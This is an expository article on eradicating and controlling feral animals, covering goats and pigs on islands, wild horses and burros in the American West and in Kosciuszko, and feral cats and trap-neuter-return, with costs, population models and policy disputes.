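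The last goats on Santiago cost far more than the average to remove. By an earlier estimate, clearing the island cost $6.1 million, including $2 million spent over a year and a half on the last 1,000 goats. That is about $2,000 for each of those goats, compared with roughly $52 for each of the others. The very last ones cost more than $10,000 each. Linda Cayot, who managed Project Isabela in its first years, told Modern Farmer that the last 5 per cent took as much effort as the first 95.

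Search time explains much of this. If a hunter covers the same area every day, halving the number of goats halves the number the hunter meets, so each kill takes twice as long. Each halving of the herd needs half as many kills as the one before, so it takes the same effort. Getting from 80,000 goats to 1,000 takes a little over six halvings, and getting from 1,000 to one takes ten more. On this simple model, which ignores breeding, the last 1,000 goats on Santiago should have taken about 60 per cent of the effort. In fact, they took about a third of the money. At the start, the hunters were probably limited more by how fast they could shoot than by how fast they could find goats, and by the end they had Judas goats to help them find the rest.

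Removing the animals did bring plants and birds back. The Galápagos rail, an endangered ground bird, recovered on several islands, and so did a tree, *Scalesia atractyloides*, that botanists had feared extinct. But on Santiago an introduced blackberry spread through the highlands once there were no goats to eat it, and the park had to start a campaign against it.

### Goats that people put back

Goats returned to cleared islands because people brought them back. Carrion and colleagues count at least twelve deliberate releases in the Galápagos between 1990 and 2011, about one every 20 months. They distinguished some of the new goats from survivors by coat colour, and learned of other releases from fishermen.

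Some fishermen and boat crews released goats to have a supply of meat, as sailors always had, and others did it in protest. Fishermen resented the limits on permits and catches set by the national park, which also manages the marine reserve around the islands. At a demonstration in 2004, a protester carried a sign threatening to put goats on Fernandina, the only large island where plant-eating animals had never been introduced. In 2008 a goat turned up on Wolf, more than 100 kilometres from the nearest town, and the ranger who shot it told Bocci that it was a message. The two rangers who made the trip took forty hours to get home against wind and current.

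A saboteur can easily impose large costs on the park by releasing a few goats. In 2009, three years after Santiago was declared free of goats, someone released six there. Monitoring the island and removing them cost $32,393, or more than $5,000 a goat. The project had already left 266 sterilised Judas goats on Isabela to join any newcomers and reveal their location. The park also tried to cut off the supply by reducing goat numbers on the inhabited islands, where the released animals came from.

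That plan ran into opposition from people who liked having goats. Farmers and fishermen had hunted them for generations, and goat stew is a local dish. One hunter told Bocci that during later culls on the Galápagos island of Santa Cruz, he and others secretly spared young goats and pregnant females. They were willing to kill goats, he said, but eradication seemed too much. Even on Santiago, some hunters had reported kills they hadn't made, until the project demanded a piece of ear as proof. The project could reach the goats and kill them faster than they bred, but it could not make the residents want them gone. Carrion and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the archipelago was quickly on its way to having no goats. Six years later, *Tangles of Care* still listed small populations on Santa Cruz, San Cristóbal and southern Isabela, all islands with towns.

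### Santa Cruz Island, California

Settlers brought pigs as farm animals to California's Santa Cruz Island, about 30 kilometres off the coast, in the 1850s. The pigs went feral, rooted up rare plants and dug through old sites of the Chumash people. They also attracted golden eagles, which hunted the island's small native fox almost to extinction. When the campaign against the pigs began in 2005, fewer than 100 foxes remained in the wild, according to the National Park Service's *Feral Pig Eradication Begins on Santa Cruz Island* (2005).

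The Park Service and the Nature Conservancy, a charity that owns most of the island, hired the New Zealand company ProHunt, whose hunters killed 5,036 pigs. The Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed* puts the cost at $5 million, or about $1,000 a pig. That is far more per animal than for the goats of Santiago, but Carrion and colleagues report that removing the pigs took only 15 months. *Application of techniques for feral pig eradication on Santa Catalina Island, California*, by Garcelon, Ryan and Schuyler, reports that more than 12,000 pigs were removed from nearby Santa Catalina between 1990 and 2003, and that the main aim for the first six of those years was to hold numbers down.

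A fast campaign gives pigs less time to breed and to learn. Hamnett, Saltré and colleagues (2024) modelled faster and slower culls on Kangaroo Island, South Australia, in *Stochastic population models to identify optimal and cost-effective harvest strategies*. To cut the population to less than a tenth of its size in three years, hunters would have to remove more than 80 per cent of the pigs each year. Over ten years, about 60 per cent a year would be enough, but the total cost would be higher. The model does not extend to complete eradication because there were no cost records for a population below about 200 pigs.

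### Deciding that none are left

On Santiago, the hunters believed they had shot the last pig in April 2000. They kept looking, laying out goat carcasses at regular distances across the island, and in October, on the seventh monitoring trip, they found another pig and poisoned it.

Many programmes still decide when to stop by rule of thumb, according to *Invasive species eradication*. A calculation does better. Let p be the probability, before any survey, that the island is clear, and let s be the chance that one survey detects animals if any remain. If the island is clear, every survey comes up empty. If it isn't, n surveys in a row come up empty with probability (1 − s)^n. After n empty surveys, the probability that the island is clear is therefore

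p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)^n).

Suppose managers start at even odds that the animals are gone, so p = 0.5, and each survey has a 60 per cent chance of detecting any survivors. Three surveys would all miss survivors with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. After three empty surveys, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.064), or 94 per cent, that the animals are gone. A fourth empty survey raises that to 97.5 per cent. If a premature declaration would cost $1 million to fix, the fourth survey cuts the expected loss from about $60,000 to $25,000, so it is worth doing if it costs less than $35,000.

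The result depends heavily on s. If each survey has only a 20 per cent chance of detecting survivors, three empty surveys raise the probability of eradication to only 66 per cent. The formula also treats surveys as independent, but a pig that has learned to avoid people may evade every survey in the same way. With s at 0.6, the chance of missing Santiago's last pig six times in a row would have been about 0.4 per cent, so the real detection chance was probably much lower. Managers can reduce the risk of repeated misses by using several unrelated methods, since a pig that avoids bait may still walk past a camera.

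The state government declared Kangaroo Island free of feral pigs on 10 June 2026. At 4,400 square kilometres, it is, as officials say, the largest island ever cleared of an established pig population, though the pigs had occupied only its western third. Bushfires in the summer of 2019–20 had killed about 90 per cent of the pigs and left roughly 500. Crews then removed 878, including pigs born during the campaign. They trapped and poisoned pigs, and shot them from the ground and from helicopters with thermal cameras. They killed the last three, all females, in March 2024. The governments had first set aside A$2.66 million for three years' work, but total funding came to A$7.5 million, or about A$8,500 a pig. In *World's largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (ConservationBytes, 2026), the ecologist Corey Bradshaw, who advised the programme, expects savings on farm damage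 to repay that within a few years.

Staff spent two years checking for surviving pigs before the declaration. PIRSA's *Kangaroo Island declared feral pig free*, from the state's primary industries department, lists more than 350 cameras, almost 1.5 million images, 362 water samples tested for pig DNA and 1,400 kilometres of searches on foot. These checks found no pigs. Waiting also improved the odds of detection, because any breeding survivors would have multiplied. The Government of South Australia's *That's all folks* describes modelling which found that a single surviving pair in March 2024 would have become 30 to 100 pigs by May 2026, a number that would have been hard to miss. A lone boar could still have stayed hidden, but it would die without young.

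## Feral horses and burros: legal protection and heritage

The free-roaming horses and burros (donkeys) of the American West descend from domestic stock, but federal law classifies them as wild and makes it a crime to kill them. Since 1971 the government has had to keep their numbers down mostly without killing healthy animals, and it has never succeeded for long. New South Wales, in Australia, gave the horses of one national park a weaker form of protection in 2018 and withdrew it in 2025.

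### Missions, ranches and the cavalry

Spanish colonists brought horses to the American mainland in 1519 and drove herds north into New Mexico at the end of that century. Missions and ranches grazed their horses on open range, and some strayed. Native peoples bred horses, traded them across the plains, and lost some. Later, ranchers turned out draught horses and thoroughbreds to breed with the loose mares, partly to produce mounts to sell to the army. When tractors and trucks replaced horses, many owners let theirs go. Most herds are therefore exoferal, a mixture of several breeds, though a few, such as the herd in Montana's Pryor Mountains, keep more of the Spanish ancestry. The burros descend largely from pack animals that prospectors abandoned in the desert.

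Ranchers saw the horses as competitors for grass. Hunters known as mustangers chased them with aircraft and trucks and sold them for pet food. In 1950 Velma Johnston, a secretary from Reno, Nevada, followed a truck dripping blood and found it full of injured horses on their way to slaughter. She began a campaign, and opponents nicknamed her Wild Horse Annie. In 1959 Congress banned hunting the horses with motor vehicles on public land, but people could still catch and kill them by other means. Johnston then enlisted schoolchildren, who sent Congress a great many letters. The Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act passed without a dissenting vote, and President Nixon signed it in December 1971.

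### What the 1971 Act requires

The Act describes the animals as "living symbols of the historic and pioneer spirit of the West". It covers unbranded, unclaimed horses and burros on land run by the Forest Service or the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the agency in charge of most federal rangeland. It does not cover herds on state, tribal or private land. Nobody may capture, brand, harass or kill a protected animal without authority.

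The BLM must keep the herds in balance with other uses of the land, and may keep them only in areas where they lived in 1971. Under a 1978 amendment, the agency should deal with surplus animals by first putting down the old and sick, then offering healthy animals for adoption, and then killing those that nobody wants. For most of the years since the late 1980s, Congress has blocked the last step through conditions in its annual spending bills. According to *Congress steps up on wild horse protections, must press for fertility control*, by the horse advocacy group Return to Freedom, the president's budget request for 2026 left those conditions out, and the spending subcommittees of both houses put them back.

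A herd has a surplus when it exceeds its "appropriate management level", or AML. The Bureau of Land Management's *Program Data* defines this level as the number of animals that can thrive in balance with other resources and uses of the public land. Each herd has a lower and an upper limit. The agency tries to cut a herd to the lower limit and let it grow back to the upper one before the next round-up. In Colorado's Piceance-East Douglas area the limits are 135 and 235 animals, which would give officials three or four years between round-ups.

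An AML partly reflects how officials divide forage among livestock, wildlife and horses. Cattle and sheep graze under permit on most of the same land. *Using Science to Improve the BLM Wild Horse and Burro Program*, a 2013 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found no consistent scientific basis for how the BLM set the levels.

### Why the numbers don't come down

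Horses have few predators on most of this range, and the National Academies found that typical herds grow by 15 to 20 per cent a year. A herd that grows at a yearly rate r doubles in

ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

years. That is 5.0 years at 15 per cent and 3.8 years at 20 per cent.

The Bureau of Land Management's *2026 Wild Horse and Burro Population Estimates* (2026) put the population at 61,523 horses and 23,943 burros on 1 March 2026. The combined total of 85,466 is more than three times the upper appropriate management level (AML) of 25,592. Half of the animals live in Nevada, and more than half of the burros live in Arizona. Idaho, with 564 horses, is the only state within its AML, and two of its six herd areas had no horses after round-ups in 2024.

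At 15 to 20 per cent annual growth, the BLM would have to remove between 12,800 and 17,100 animals a year to keep the population at 85,466. In the 2025 fiscal year it removed 7,853 and placed 8,080 in private care. If the herds numbered 25,592, the BLM's upper limit, the yearly surplus would be only 3,800 to 5,100, and adopters and buyers could take all of those animals. The current system could therefore keep the herds at that limit, but it can't reduce them to it. Doing so would mean taking almost 60,000 animals off the range, and in May 2026 the agency's corrals and pastures had room for fewer than 21,000 more.

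Between 2013 and 2017 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) removed fewer than 3,500 animals a year on average, and the population grew. The Congressional Research Service's *Wild Horse and Burro Management* (2022) gives a count of 40,605 for 2013. By 2020 the estimate had passed 95,000, according to the BLM's *Wild horse and burro herd size relatively unchanged since last year* (2023), though some of that rise probably came from better counting. The agency then removed far more animals, including a record 20,193 in 2022. The estimate fell to 73,130 by March 2025, then rose 17 per cent over the following year.

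Removing more than 63,000 wild horses and burros over five years held the population steady. Return to Freedom's *BLM wild horse and burro population estimate climbs; 14,378 to be captured* reports that the total is back within 723 animals of its level five years earlier, and the group calls the removals futile. Without them, however, a population of 86,000 growing at 15 per cent would have doubled in that time unless it ran short of food or water. The National Academies made a more serious criticism, warning that removals leave more food for the survivors, which, as with pigs, therefore keep breeding at close to their maximum rate.

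Advocates also distrust the count. Wild Horse Education's *BLM’s 2026 Population Statistics Report* (2026) calls it a political tool designed to create a sense of crisis. Single-year figures do call for caution, because the BLM carries some herds forward from old surveys. It last surveyed one group of burros in California in 2011. The latest count also shows a net rise of 17 per cent in a year when removals continued. That is near the limit of how fast horse herds can grow, so part of the rise may be a correction to earlier estimates. However, the National Academies thought that the agency's older methods missed 20 to 30 per cent of the animals, whereas the advocates suspect an overcount.

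### Round-ups, holding and adoption

Most round-ups use helicopters to drive the horses into a funnel of fencing that leads to a corral. *Wild horse helicopter roundups in Colorado this summer* (Brown, 2026) puts the cost of the summer's operations at $900,000, with more than 800 horses caught by late August. That is at most about $1,100 a horse.

Keeping the animals costs far more than rounding them up. In May 2026 the BLM was feeding 58,025 unadopted animals, more than two for every three on the range. Holding took $101 million of the programme's $153 million in 2024, while round-ups took $8 million. With about 62,000 animals in holding, that comes to roughly $1,600 each a year. A young unadopted horse could live another twenty years, at a total cost of over $30,000. The programme's spending has doubled since 2012, and each year of heavy removals adds holding costs that last for decades.

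In 2019 the BLM began paying people $1,000 to adopt an untrained horse or burro. Adoptions rose from 3,158 in 2018 to 7,369 in 2021. That year the New York Times reported that some adopters had collected the money and then sold the animals at auctions where slaughter dealers buy. In March 2025 a federal court in Colorado struck down the payments because the agency had skipped legally required steps when it introduced them. Adoptions fell to 4,330 that year, but they had been falling since 2021, before the payments ended.

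Outright sales more than doubled in 2025, to 3,718. The BLM's policy is not to sell to slaughterhouses or their buyers, but it has little control over a horse once ownership has passed. *2026 Should Be the Year Congress Ends the Export of American Horses* (2026), by the animal welfare charity ASPCA, cites a New York Times article of August 2026 that found thousands of wild horses and burros were probably going to slaughter. No horse slaughterhouse operates in the United States, so dealers truck the animals to Mexico and Canada. The charity wants Congress to ban that trade.

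Wildlife groups oppose tighter limits on disposing of feral horses. The Wildlife Society's *AWCP letter of opposition to the SAFE amendment* asked senators in 2026 not to make the yearly restrictions permanent, because the present numbers of horses harm native wildlife. If Congress forbids killing surplus horses and also prevents them from leaving holding facilities in other ways, either holding costs rise or the horses stay on the range.

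### Fertility vaccines

The most widely used contraceptive vaccine, PZP, contains proteins from the outer coat of pig eggs. A vaccinated mare makes antibodies that also bind to the coat of her own eggs, so sperm can't get in. The basic version lasts about a year, so someone has to find the mare again for a booster. Slow-release pellets last longer. Another vaccine, GonaCon, blocks the hormone that drives the reproductive cycle. In 2013 the National Academies rated PZP and GonaCon among the most promising methods available.

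PZP has worked on Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland, where the horses are few and used to people. The National Park Service began treating mares there in 1994, and the herd fell from a peak of about 175 to fewer than 100. A much larger project treats horses on the Virginia Range, near Reno. World Animal News' *A Ban On The Slaughter Of Wild Horses & Burros Reaffirmed* (2025) credits the advocacy group behind it with more than 10,000 treatments in five years across several herds, more than twice as many as the BLM gave. The agency's own figures put it closer to twice as many.

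The BLM gave only 921 treatments in 2025, fewer than in 2012. It says darting isn't practical for most herds because the horses avoid people and the areas are vast. Its staff have to round up remote herds, vaccinate the mares and release them. That is a fair point about central Nevada, but it doesn't explain the decline since 2012.

Even a perfect vaccine would reduce numbers slowly. Suppose that 5 per cent of a herd dies each year and foals add 23 per cent, so the herd grows by 18 per cent. The vaccine would have to prevent nearly four-fifths of births to stop the growth. If it prevented every birth, the herd would shrink by only 5 per cent a year and take more than twenty years to fall from 85,466 animals to 25,592. Vaccines therefore suit a herd that is already near its target size. Advocates are right that vaccines could then replace most round-ups, but a large removal would have to come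 first, unless people accept another two decades of high numbers.

### The brumbies of Kosciuszko

Australians call their feral horses brumbies. The best known live in Kosciuszko National Park, in the Snowy Mountains of New South Wales, where stockmen grazed cattle and sheep until the mid-twentieth century. Banjo Paterson's poem *The Man from Snowy River* (1890), about a chase after wild horses, made them part of national folklore. In 2000 rangers shot 606 horses from helicopters in another park in the state, and the public outcry led the state government to ban the method in its national parks.

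John Barilaro, then deputy premier of New South Wales, introduced the Kosciuszko Wild Horse Heritage Act in 2018. The management plan that followed required the number of horses to fall to 3,000 by mid-2027, and required rangers to keep at least that many in about a third of the park. The heritage in those areas includes huts, yards, traps, tracks, stories and family connections, according to NSW Environment and Heritage, the state's environment agency.

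At first rangers relied on trapping, rehoming and shooting from the ground. Official surveys put the population at 18,814 in 2022 and 17,393 in 2023, a difference well within the surveys' margin of error. In October 2023 the government allowed aerial shooting again. By the end of 2025 NSW Environment and Heritage had recorded 9,198 removals under the plan. Two-thirds of the horses were shot from the air, and 1,165 were rehomed.

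The counts then became unreliable. *A survey of the wild horse population in Kosciuszko National Park* (2025) projected 13,050 horses for late 2024, after allowing for culling and births, but its highest estimate was 3,949. The government stopped aerial shooting early in 2025. Jack Gough of the Invasive Species Council, a conservation group that supports the cull, told AAP that officials should use the upper limit of the estimate, since the horses increase by about 18 per cent a year. SBS's *Fears for fragile ecosystems as brumby population explodes in iconic national park* (2026) reports that the next survey, in late 2025, produced a range of 6,476 to 16,411 horses.

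Breeding can't account for that increase. At 18 per cent growth, 3,949 horses would become about 4,660 in a year. The two surveys are consistent only if the true number in 2024 was near the top of its published range, which was 5,639, and the true number in 2025 was near the bottom of its range.

The trouble lies in the method. A helicopter flies along parallel lines 61 metres above the ground while observers record each group of horses and its distance from the line. They miss more of the distant groups, so analysts fit a curve to show how the chance of detection falls with distance, and work out from it the width of the strip that the observers in effect searched. The density of horses is

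(groups seen / length flown) × average group size / (2 × effective width on each side).

Suppose observers see 100 groups of four horses along 1,000 kilometres. If they effectively searched 100 metres on each side, the estimate is two horses per square kilometre. If the curve implies that they effectively searched only 50 metres on each side, the estimate doubles to four.

In 2025 the preferred detection curve fell by almost 60 per cent within the first 20 metres. One of the experts whose reviews NSW Environment and Heritage (2026) published found this implausible. From a height of 61 metres, a horse 20 metres to the side is only about 3 metres further away than one directly below. The reviewer suspected that differences in how two observers searched had inflated the estimate, and wanted analysts to use the same shape of curve for every year. A second reviewer thought the analysis was clear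 and thorough, but objected to applying the average density to steep ground that nobody had surveyed. The 2024 estimate may have been too low because horses might have been avoiding helicopters after the shooting, though the survey report also raised the possibility that earlier surveys had counted some horses twice.

Opponents of the cull had been disputing the numbers for years. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* cited estimates of 12,511 horses in 2020 and 12,774 in 2022 as evidence against growth of 15 to 20 per cent a year. The margins of error are too wide for two surveys to confirm or rule out that rate. Campaigners also paid for their own recount, which found fewer horses. The ecologist Don Fletcher replied that experienced ecologists had expected a lower count because of the recount's design. The sceptics' distrust of the official figures now looks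 more justified than it did, but every official estimate for 2025 is still more than twice the target.

### The law after the repeal

Joe McGirr, an independent state MP, introduced a bill to repeal the 2018 Act. The bill passed on 27 November 2025 and became law on 3 December, according to NSW Parliament's *Kosciuszko Wild Horse Heritage Repeal Bill 2025* (2025). The Monaro Post reports that its opponents included the rural-based National Party and an Animal Justice Party MP. The National Party wanted to protect a rural tradition, while the Animal Justice MP objected to killing animals.

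The repeal has changed little in practice so far. NSW Environment and Heritage says that the old plan stays in force until a new one replaces it, which must happen by 1 November 2027. Until then, rangers must still aim for 3,000 horses and keep the areas set aside for them. The government planned to resume aerial shooting in June 2026. Reaching the target means removing about 3,500 horses if the low end of the 2025 range is right, or more than 13,000 if the high end is, plus any foals born in the meantime.

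NSW Environment and Heritage's *Animal Welfare Assessment of Feral Horse Aerial Shooting* (2026) reports that an independent assessment in September 2026 found the shooting's welfare outcomes comparable to those of other aerial programmes. The Invasive Species Council's *Third vet review confirms Kosciuszko horse control humane as court rejects bid* (2026) adds that the assessors saw no horse left wounded and alive, and that a court refused to stop the programme. The assessors could judge only the shooting they watched, so their findings don't disprove reports of injured horses on other days. A vet commissioned by the state to study fertility control concluded that it could not manage the horses across the whole park but might suit small, isolated herds.

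### Heritage, welfare and damage

Defenders of the horses value them for their history with people. That is an unusual reason to protect an animal in a nature reserve, but governments protect old buildings for similar reasons. But Aboriginal people have older ties to the same land. Swain (2026), in *Kosciuszko’s oldest heritage deserves a voice*, objects that the debate leaves out Country, the Aboriginal term for ancestral land and everything that belongs to it. A 2018 article in The Conversation proposed keeping brumbies on private land near the park, noting that a herd from Coffin Bay in South Australia already lives on private land. This would preserve the horses and their stories, but people would no longer see them running free in the mountains.

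The United States catches its surplus horses alive, which breaks up their family bands, and keeps many of them in captivity for life. *Federal government thins the herds of wild horses in Colorado* (Sieg, 2026) reports that activists call the removals inhumane. Australia shoots most of its surplus horses, which is worse for those that die but spares them capture and transport. Leaving a herd alone also harms the horses' welfare, because the herd grows until thirst or hunger stops it.

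The evidence of damage is clearest in Kosciuszko, where cattle no longer graze. Horses there trample bogs and stream banks that the northern corroboree frog and a small fish, the stocky galaxias, need to survive. In the American West, horses share the range with livestock that far outnumber them, and advocates reasonably ask why the horses should go first. But the BLM can order ranchers to move cattle off worn-out land, while horses graze it all year. Horses also crowd other animals away from water. *Influence of exotic horses on the use of water by communities of native wildlife in a semi-arid environment* (Hall et al., 2016) found fewer native species at desert water sources that horses used. Burros can have the opposite effect. *Equids engineer desert water availability* (Lundgren et al., 2021) found that burros dug wells in dry stream beds and that many other species drank from them.

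### The returned-native argument

The horse family evolved in North America over some 55 million years. Horses crossed into Asia by land bridge and died out in America around 10,000 years ago, possibly in part because of human hunting. In *Wild Horses as Native North American Wildlife*, Jay Kirkpatrick and Patricia Fazio argue that the Spanish therefore reintroduced a native animal. They hold that domestication changed horses only superficially, and that an animal's origin matters more than how long it was away. Ancient DNA partly supports their argument by showing that the last American horses were closely related to Eurasian horses.

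Critics reply that the land has changed since horses disappeared from it. Several of the large predators that once hunted them are extinct, the climate is different, and today's plants and animals have lived without horses for thousands of generations. People have also changed the horses through thousands of years of selective breeding. The argument for horses doesn't extend to burros, which descend from the African wild ass.

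Classifying the horse as native would not determine how many horses there should be. Elk and deer are native, and state agencies still let hunters kill some every year. The argument that horses are native does more to weaken the claim that they don't belong on the range at all, but the 1971 Act already rules out that position.

### Is Przewalski's horse feral?

For more than a century, zoologists regarded Przewalski's horse, a stocky, sand-coloured animal from Mongolia, as the last truly wild horse. It vanished from the wild in the 1960s, and conservationists later reintroduced zoo-bred animals. Gaunitz and colleagues (2018) argued in *Ancient Genomes Revisit the Ancestry of Domestic and Przewalski's Horses* that it is feral. They sequenced 42 ancient horses, including 20 from Botai, a settlement in Kazakhstan about 5,500 years old, and found that Przewalski's horses descend from the Botai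 population. Modern domestic horses, including mustangs and brumbies, come from a different population and have only about 3 per cent Botai ancestry.

The DNA shows that Przewalski's horse descends from the horses at Botai, but it is feral only if the people of Botai bred those horses. Archaeologists had thought they did because they found what looked like corrals, traces of mare's milk in pots and tooth wear that resembled damage from a bit. Taylor and Barrón-Ortiz (2021), in *Rethinking the evidence for early horse domestication at Botai*, showed that similar wear occurs in wild horses that never wore a bit, and argued that the Botai people were hunters. Alan Outram and other archaeologists who had worked on the site defended the original interpretation, citing the milk and the corrals.

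Genetic evidence has since given some support to the view that people at Botai herded horses. *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 BCE* (Librado et al., 2024) estimated the time between generations from ancient genomes and found that it had shortened markedly at Botai, as it would if people were breeding mares young. This makes it likely that people had some control over breeding, but it doesn't show how long they kept that control or how much it changed the animals. If people did breed horses at Botai, Przewalski's horse has been feral for about 5,000 years, and every horse alive today descends from horses that people once bred.

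## Feral cats, wildlife and the dispute over trap-neuter-return

Feral cats kill large numbers of wild animals and have helped drive dozens of island species extinct. But many people love cats and object to killing them. A common compromise in towns is trap-neuter-return (TNR), in which volunteers or city staff catch free-roaming cats, sterilise them and release them in the same place. Supporters consider TNR humane and effective. Many conservation biologists respond that it seldom reduces cat numbers much and that the released cats keep hunting.

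### Why cats go wild easily

*Living Wild in a Mediterranean Island* describes how wildcats settled in early farming villages to hunt the rats and other pests there. People had little reason to breed the hunting out of these cats' descendants, most of which kept choosing their own mates.

Pet cats hunt even when they are well fed. *Uncontrolled Outdoor Access for Cats* cites a study in the south-eastern United States in which roaming pet cats wore video cameras for a week. Forty-four per cent of the cats hunted wildlife, and they brought home only 23 per cent of what they caught.

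A cat can also live for months without a water supply by getting moisture from its food, as Lepczyk, Fantle-Lepczyk and colleagues (2023) note in *A global synthesis and assessment of free-ranging domestic cat diet*. Cats breed young and quickly. Where food is scarce they live mostly alone in large territories, but they gather in dense colonies around feeding stations and rubbish. *Spatial and Temporal Movements of Free-Roaming Cats and Wildlife* reports population densities worldwide from 0.1 to more than 1,000 cats per square kilometre.

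Roaming pets, barn cats, strays that several households feed, and colonies with regular caretakers all fall between the indoor pet and the cat that avoids people altogether. One cat can belong to several of these groups during its life. Authors define "feral" and "unowned" differently, so the terms often refer to different groups of cats.

### Counting what cats kill

The best-known estimate comes from Loss, Will and Marra (2013), in *The impact of free-ranging domestic cats on wildlife of the United States*. They put the yearly toll in the 48 contiguous states at 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds and 6.3 to 22.3 billion mammals. Nobody counted these deaths. The team collected published estimates of how many cats there are and how many animals each one kills, and multiplied them. For unowned cats, the calculation is

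deaths per year = number of cats × share that hunt × kills per hunting cat.

For unowned cats, the middle values are 55 million cats, 90 per cent of them hunting, and 34.7 birds per hunting cat, which give about 1.7 billion birds. For pets, the team also allowed for the share that go outdoors and for prey that owners never see, and the middle values give about 760 million birds. Since every input was uncertain, the team drew a value for each at random from its plausible range and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. The published limits contain the central 95 per cent of the results. The medians were 2.4 billion birds and 12.3 billion mammals, with unowned cats accounting for 69 per cent of the birds and 89 per cent of the mammals.

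The least certain input is the number of unowned cats, which Loss and colleagues could only put between 30 and 80 million. This uncertainty accounts for 42 per cent of the variation in the bird estimate and 51 per cent in the mammal estimate. The kill rates are also rough. Most studies of unowned cats examined stomachs or droppings, and the team treated each sample as one day's food. If a tenth of the samples contained bird remains, they counted 36.5 birds per cat per year. This method probably undercounts kills, because a cat digests its prey within about 12 hours. But four of the five American studies they cite for especially high mammal kills date from 1940 to 1953, and the cats in them may not be typical of unowned cats today.

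The study method also affects which prey researchers find. In *A Global Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Methods Used to Evaluate Predation*, Lockwood and Huck (2025) compared 88 studies. Collar cameras recorded the smallest proportion of mammals and the largest of reptiles and amphibians. Owners reported a larger share of birds, probably because feathers and other remains are easy to notice.

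Feral cats in Australia kill over 1.5 billion native mammals, birds, reptiles and frogs a year, plus 1.1 billion invertebrates, according to official figures in *War on feral cats* (Plibersek, 2024), a press release from the then environment minister. With about 2.8 million feral cats in the country, that is roughly 540 vertebrates per cat per year, or three every two days. This is about twice the rate that Loss and colleagues used, but their rate covered only birds and mammals, and Australian cats also eat many reptiles. *Fighting Australia’s cat problem with the genomes of ferals* (Eco News, 2026) puts the total at more than two billion native animals, which is compatible with the official figures if it includes invertebrates.

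Lepczyk and colleagues searched 533 studies for the species that cats eat and found 2,084, including about 9 per cent of the world's known birds and 6 per cent of its mammals. Of these, 347 were extinct, threatened or near threatened on the Red List, the international register of extinction risk. Such species made up 25 per cent of those eaten on islands and 9 per cent on continents. The true number of species eaten is certainly higher, because the list keeps growing as researchers publish more studies, and two-thirds of the studies came from Australia or North America.

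However, a species' presence in cats' diet is weak evidence that cats harm it. The list includes domestic cattle, which cats must have scavenged, and green turtles, which they must have scavenged or caught very young. The house mouse appeared most often, in 158 studies. Diet studies can also miss harm, because cats kill some animals without eating them.

### Extinctions on islands

Many island birds and reptiles evolved without predatory mammals, and cats have done their worst damage to these species. Loss and colleagues cite a review that found cats had caused or contributed to 33 extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles on islands, 14 per cent of all the modern extinctions recorded in those groups. Lepczyk and colleagues cite a later worldwide figure of 26 per cent. Both figures include extinctions to which other causes, such as rats or forest clearing, also contributed. *High variability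 within pet foods prevents the identification of native species* overstates the role of cats by calling them "directly responsible" for all 33. It also reports that cats now harm 175 threatened species on 120 islands.

Eleven of the species in the diet records have since become extinct, at least in the wild. Nine lived only on islands, including the Stephens Island wren of New Zealand and the Hawaiian crow. The other two, a parrot and a rabbit-rat, lived on the Australian mainland, where native animals had also evolved without cats. According to Plibersek's release, cats contributed to two-thirds of Australia's mammal extinctions.

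### Do the deaths reduce wild populations?

Critics of the large American estimates object that a count of deaths doesn't show that a population is shrinking. Suppose 100 young birds leave their nests near a village with enough winter food for only 40. If cats kill 30 of them in autumn, the remaining 70 compete for the food and 40 still survive. Biologists call such deaths compensatory. If cats instead kill 30 of the 40 survivors in spring, only ten are left to breed. These deaths are additive, and a yearly total counts them together with the compensatory ones.

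*Outdoor domestic cats and wildlife* makes this case using an English study from the 1980s. About 70 cats in one village brought home an average of 14 animals each in a year, and the researchers estimated that cats caused 30 per cent of the village's sparrow deaths. Yet the village had more sparrows than the average British village. News reports then applied the figures to the whole country, which the researchers had been careful not to do. Heavy predation and a dense sparrow population can therefore coexist, though there might have been even more sparrows without the cats.

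Loss and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that total deaths are of limited use for setting priorities and that researchers need to compare deaths with population size for each species. North America had an estimated 10 to 20 billion land birds, so their median estimate of annual deaths would equal 12 to 24 per cent of that population, though many of the birds killed had presumably hatched that season. They think losses on this scale are probably causing some species to decline in some regions, and cite studies from three continents in which cats reduced local populations. *Population impacts of free ranging domestic cats on mainland vertebrates* (Loss and Marra, 2017) describes the environmental effects as substantial.

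The evidence is better when researchers follow a known group of animals. New Zealand's Department of Conservation reports in *What you need to know now feral cats are on the Predator* (2025) that predators killed 40 per cent of the kea, a large alpine parrot, monitored at two mountain passes in 2020. Feral cats and stoats each accounted for half of these deaths, so cats killed a fifth of the monitored birds in one year. Kea live long and breed slowly, so they can't easily replace such losses. Lepczyk and colleagues add that cats' presence can frighten animals away from food and reduce their breeding success, effects that a count of kills would miss.

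The objection is therefore strongest for common birds in places like English villages and American suburbs, where the effect of cats on populations is still uncertain, and much weaker for island species and small Australian mammals. The Biodiversity Council's *Denialism doesn’t change the reality that roaming pet cats are a scourge*, a statement by Australian scientists in September 2026, warns against playing down the harm done by pet cats as well as feral ones.

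### How trap-neuter-return works

Volunteers or city staff set baited cage traps where cats feed and take the cats they catch to a clinic. A vet sterilises each cat, often vaccinates it, and marks one ear to show that it has been sterilised. After the cat recovers, someone returns it to where it lived. Caretakers often keep feeding the colony. The sterilised cats have no more young, so the colony should shrink as they die.

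Whether it does depends on the share of cats that are sterile. Suppose that a share s of the cats survives each year, that cats arriving from outside add a share i, and that without sterilisation each cat would on average add b young that live to adulthood. If a share v of the cats is sterile, the number holds steady when

s + i + b(1 − v) = 1, or v = 1 − (1 − s − i)/b.

With s = 0.7, b = 1.2 and no arrivals, 75 per cent of the cats must be sterile to keep the population steady. The required share rises to 83 per cent if arrivals add 10 per cent a year, if adult survival improves to 0.8, or if 50 per cent more kittens reach adulthood. Any one of these changes is enough, and all three together raise it to 94 per cent. These values are only illustrative, but they show why a programme can sterilise most of a colony and still fail to shrink it.

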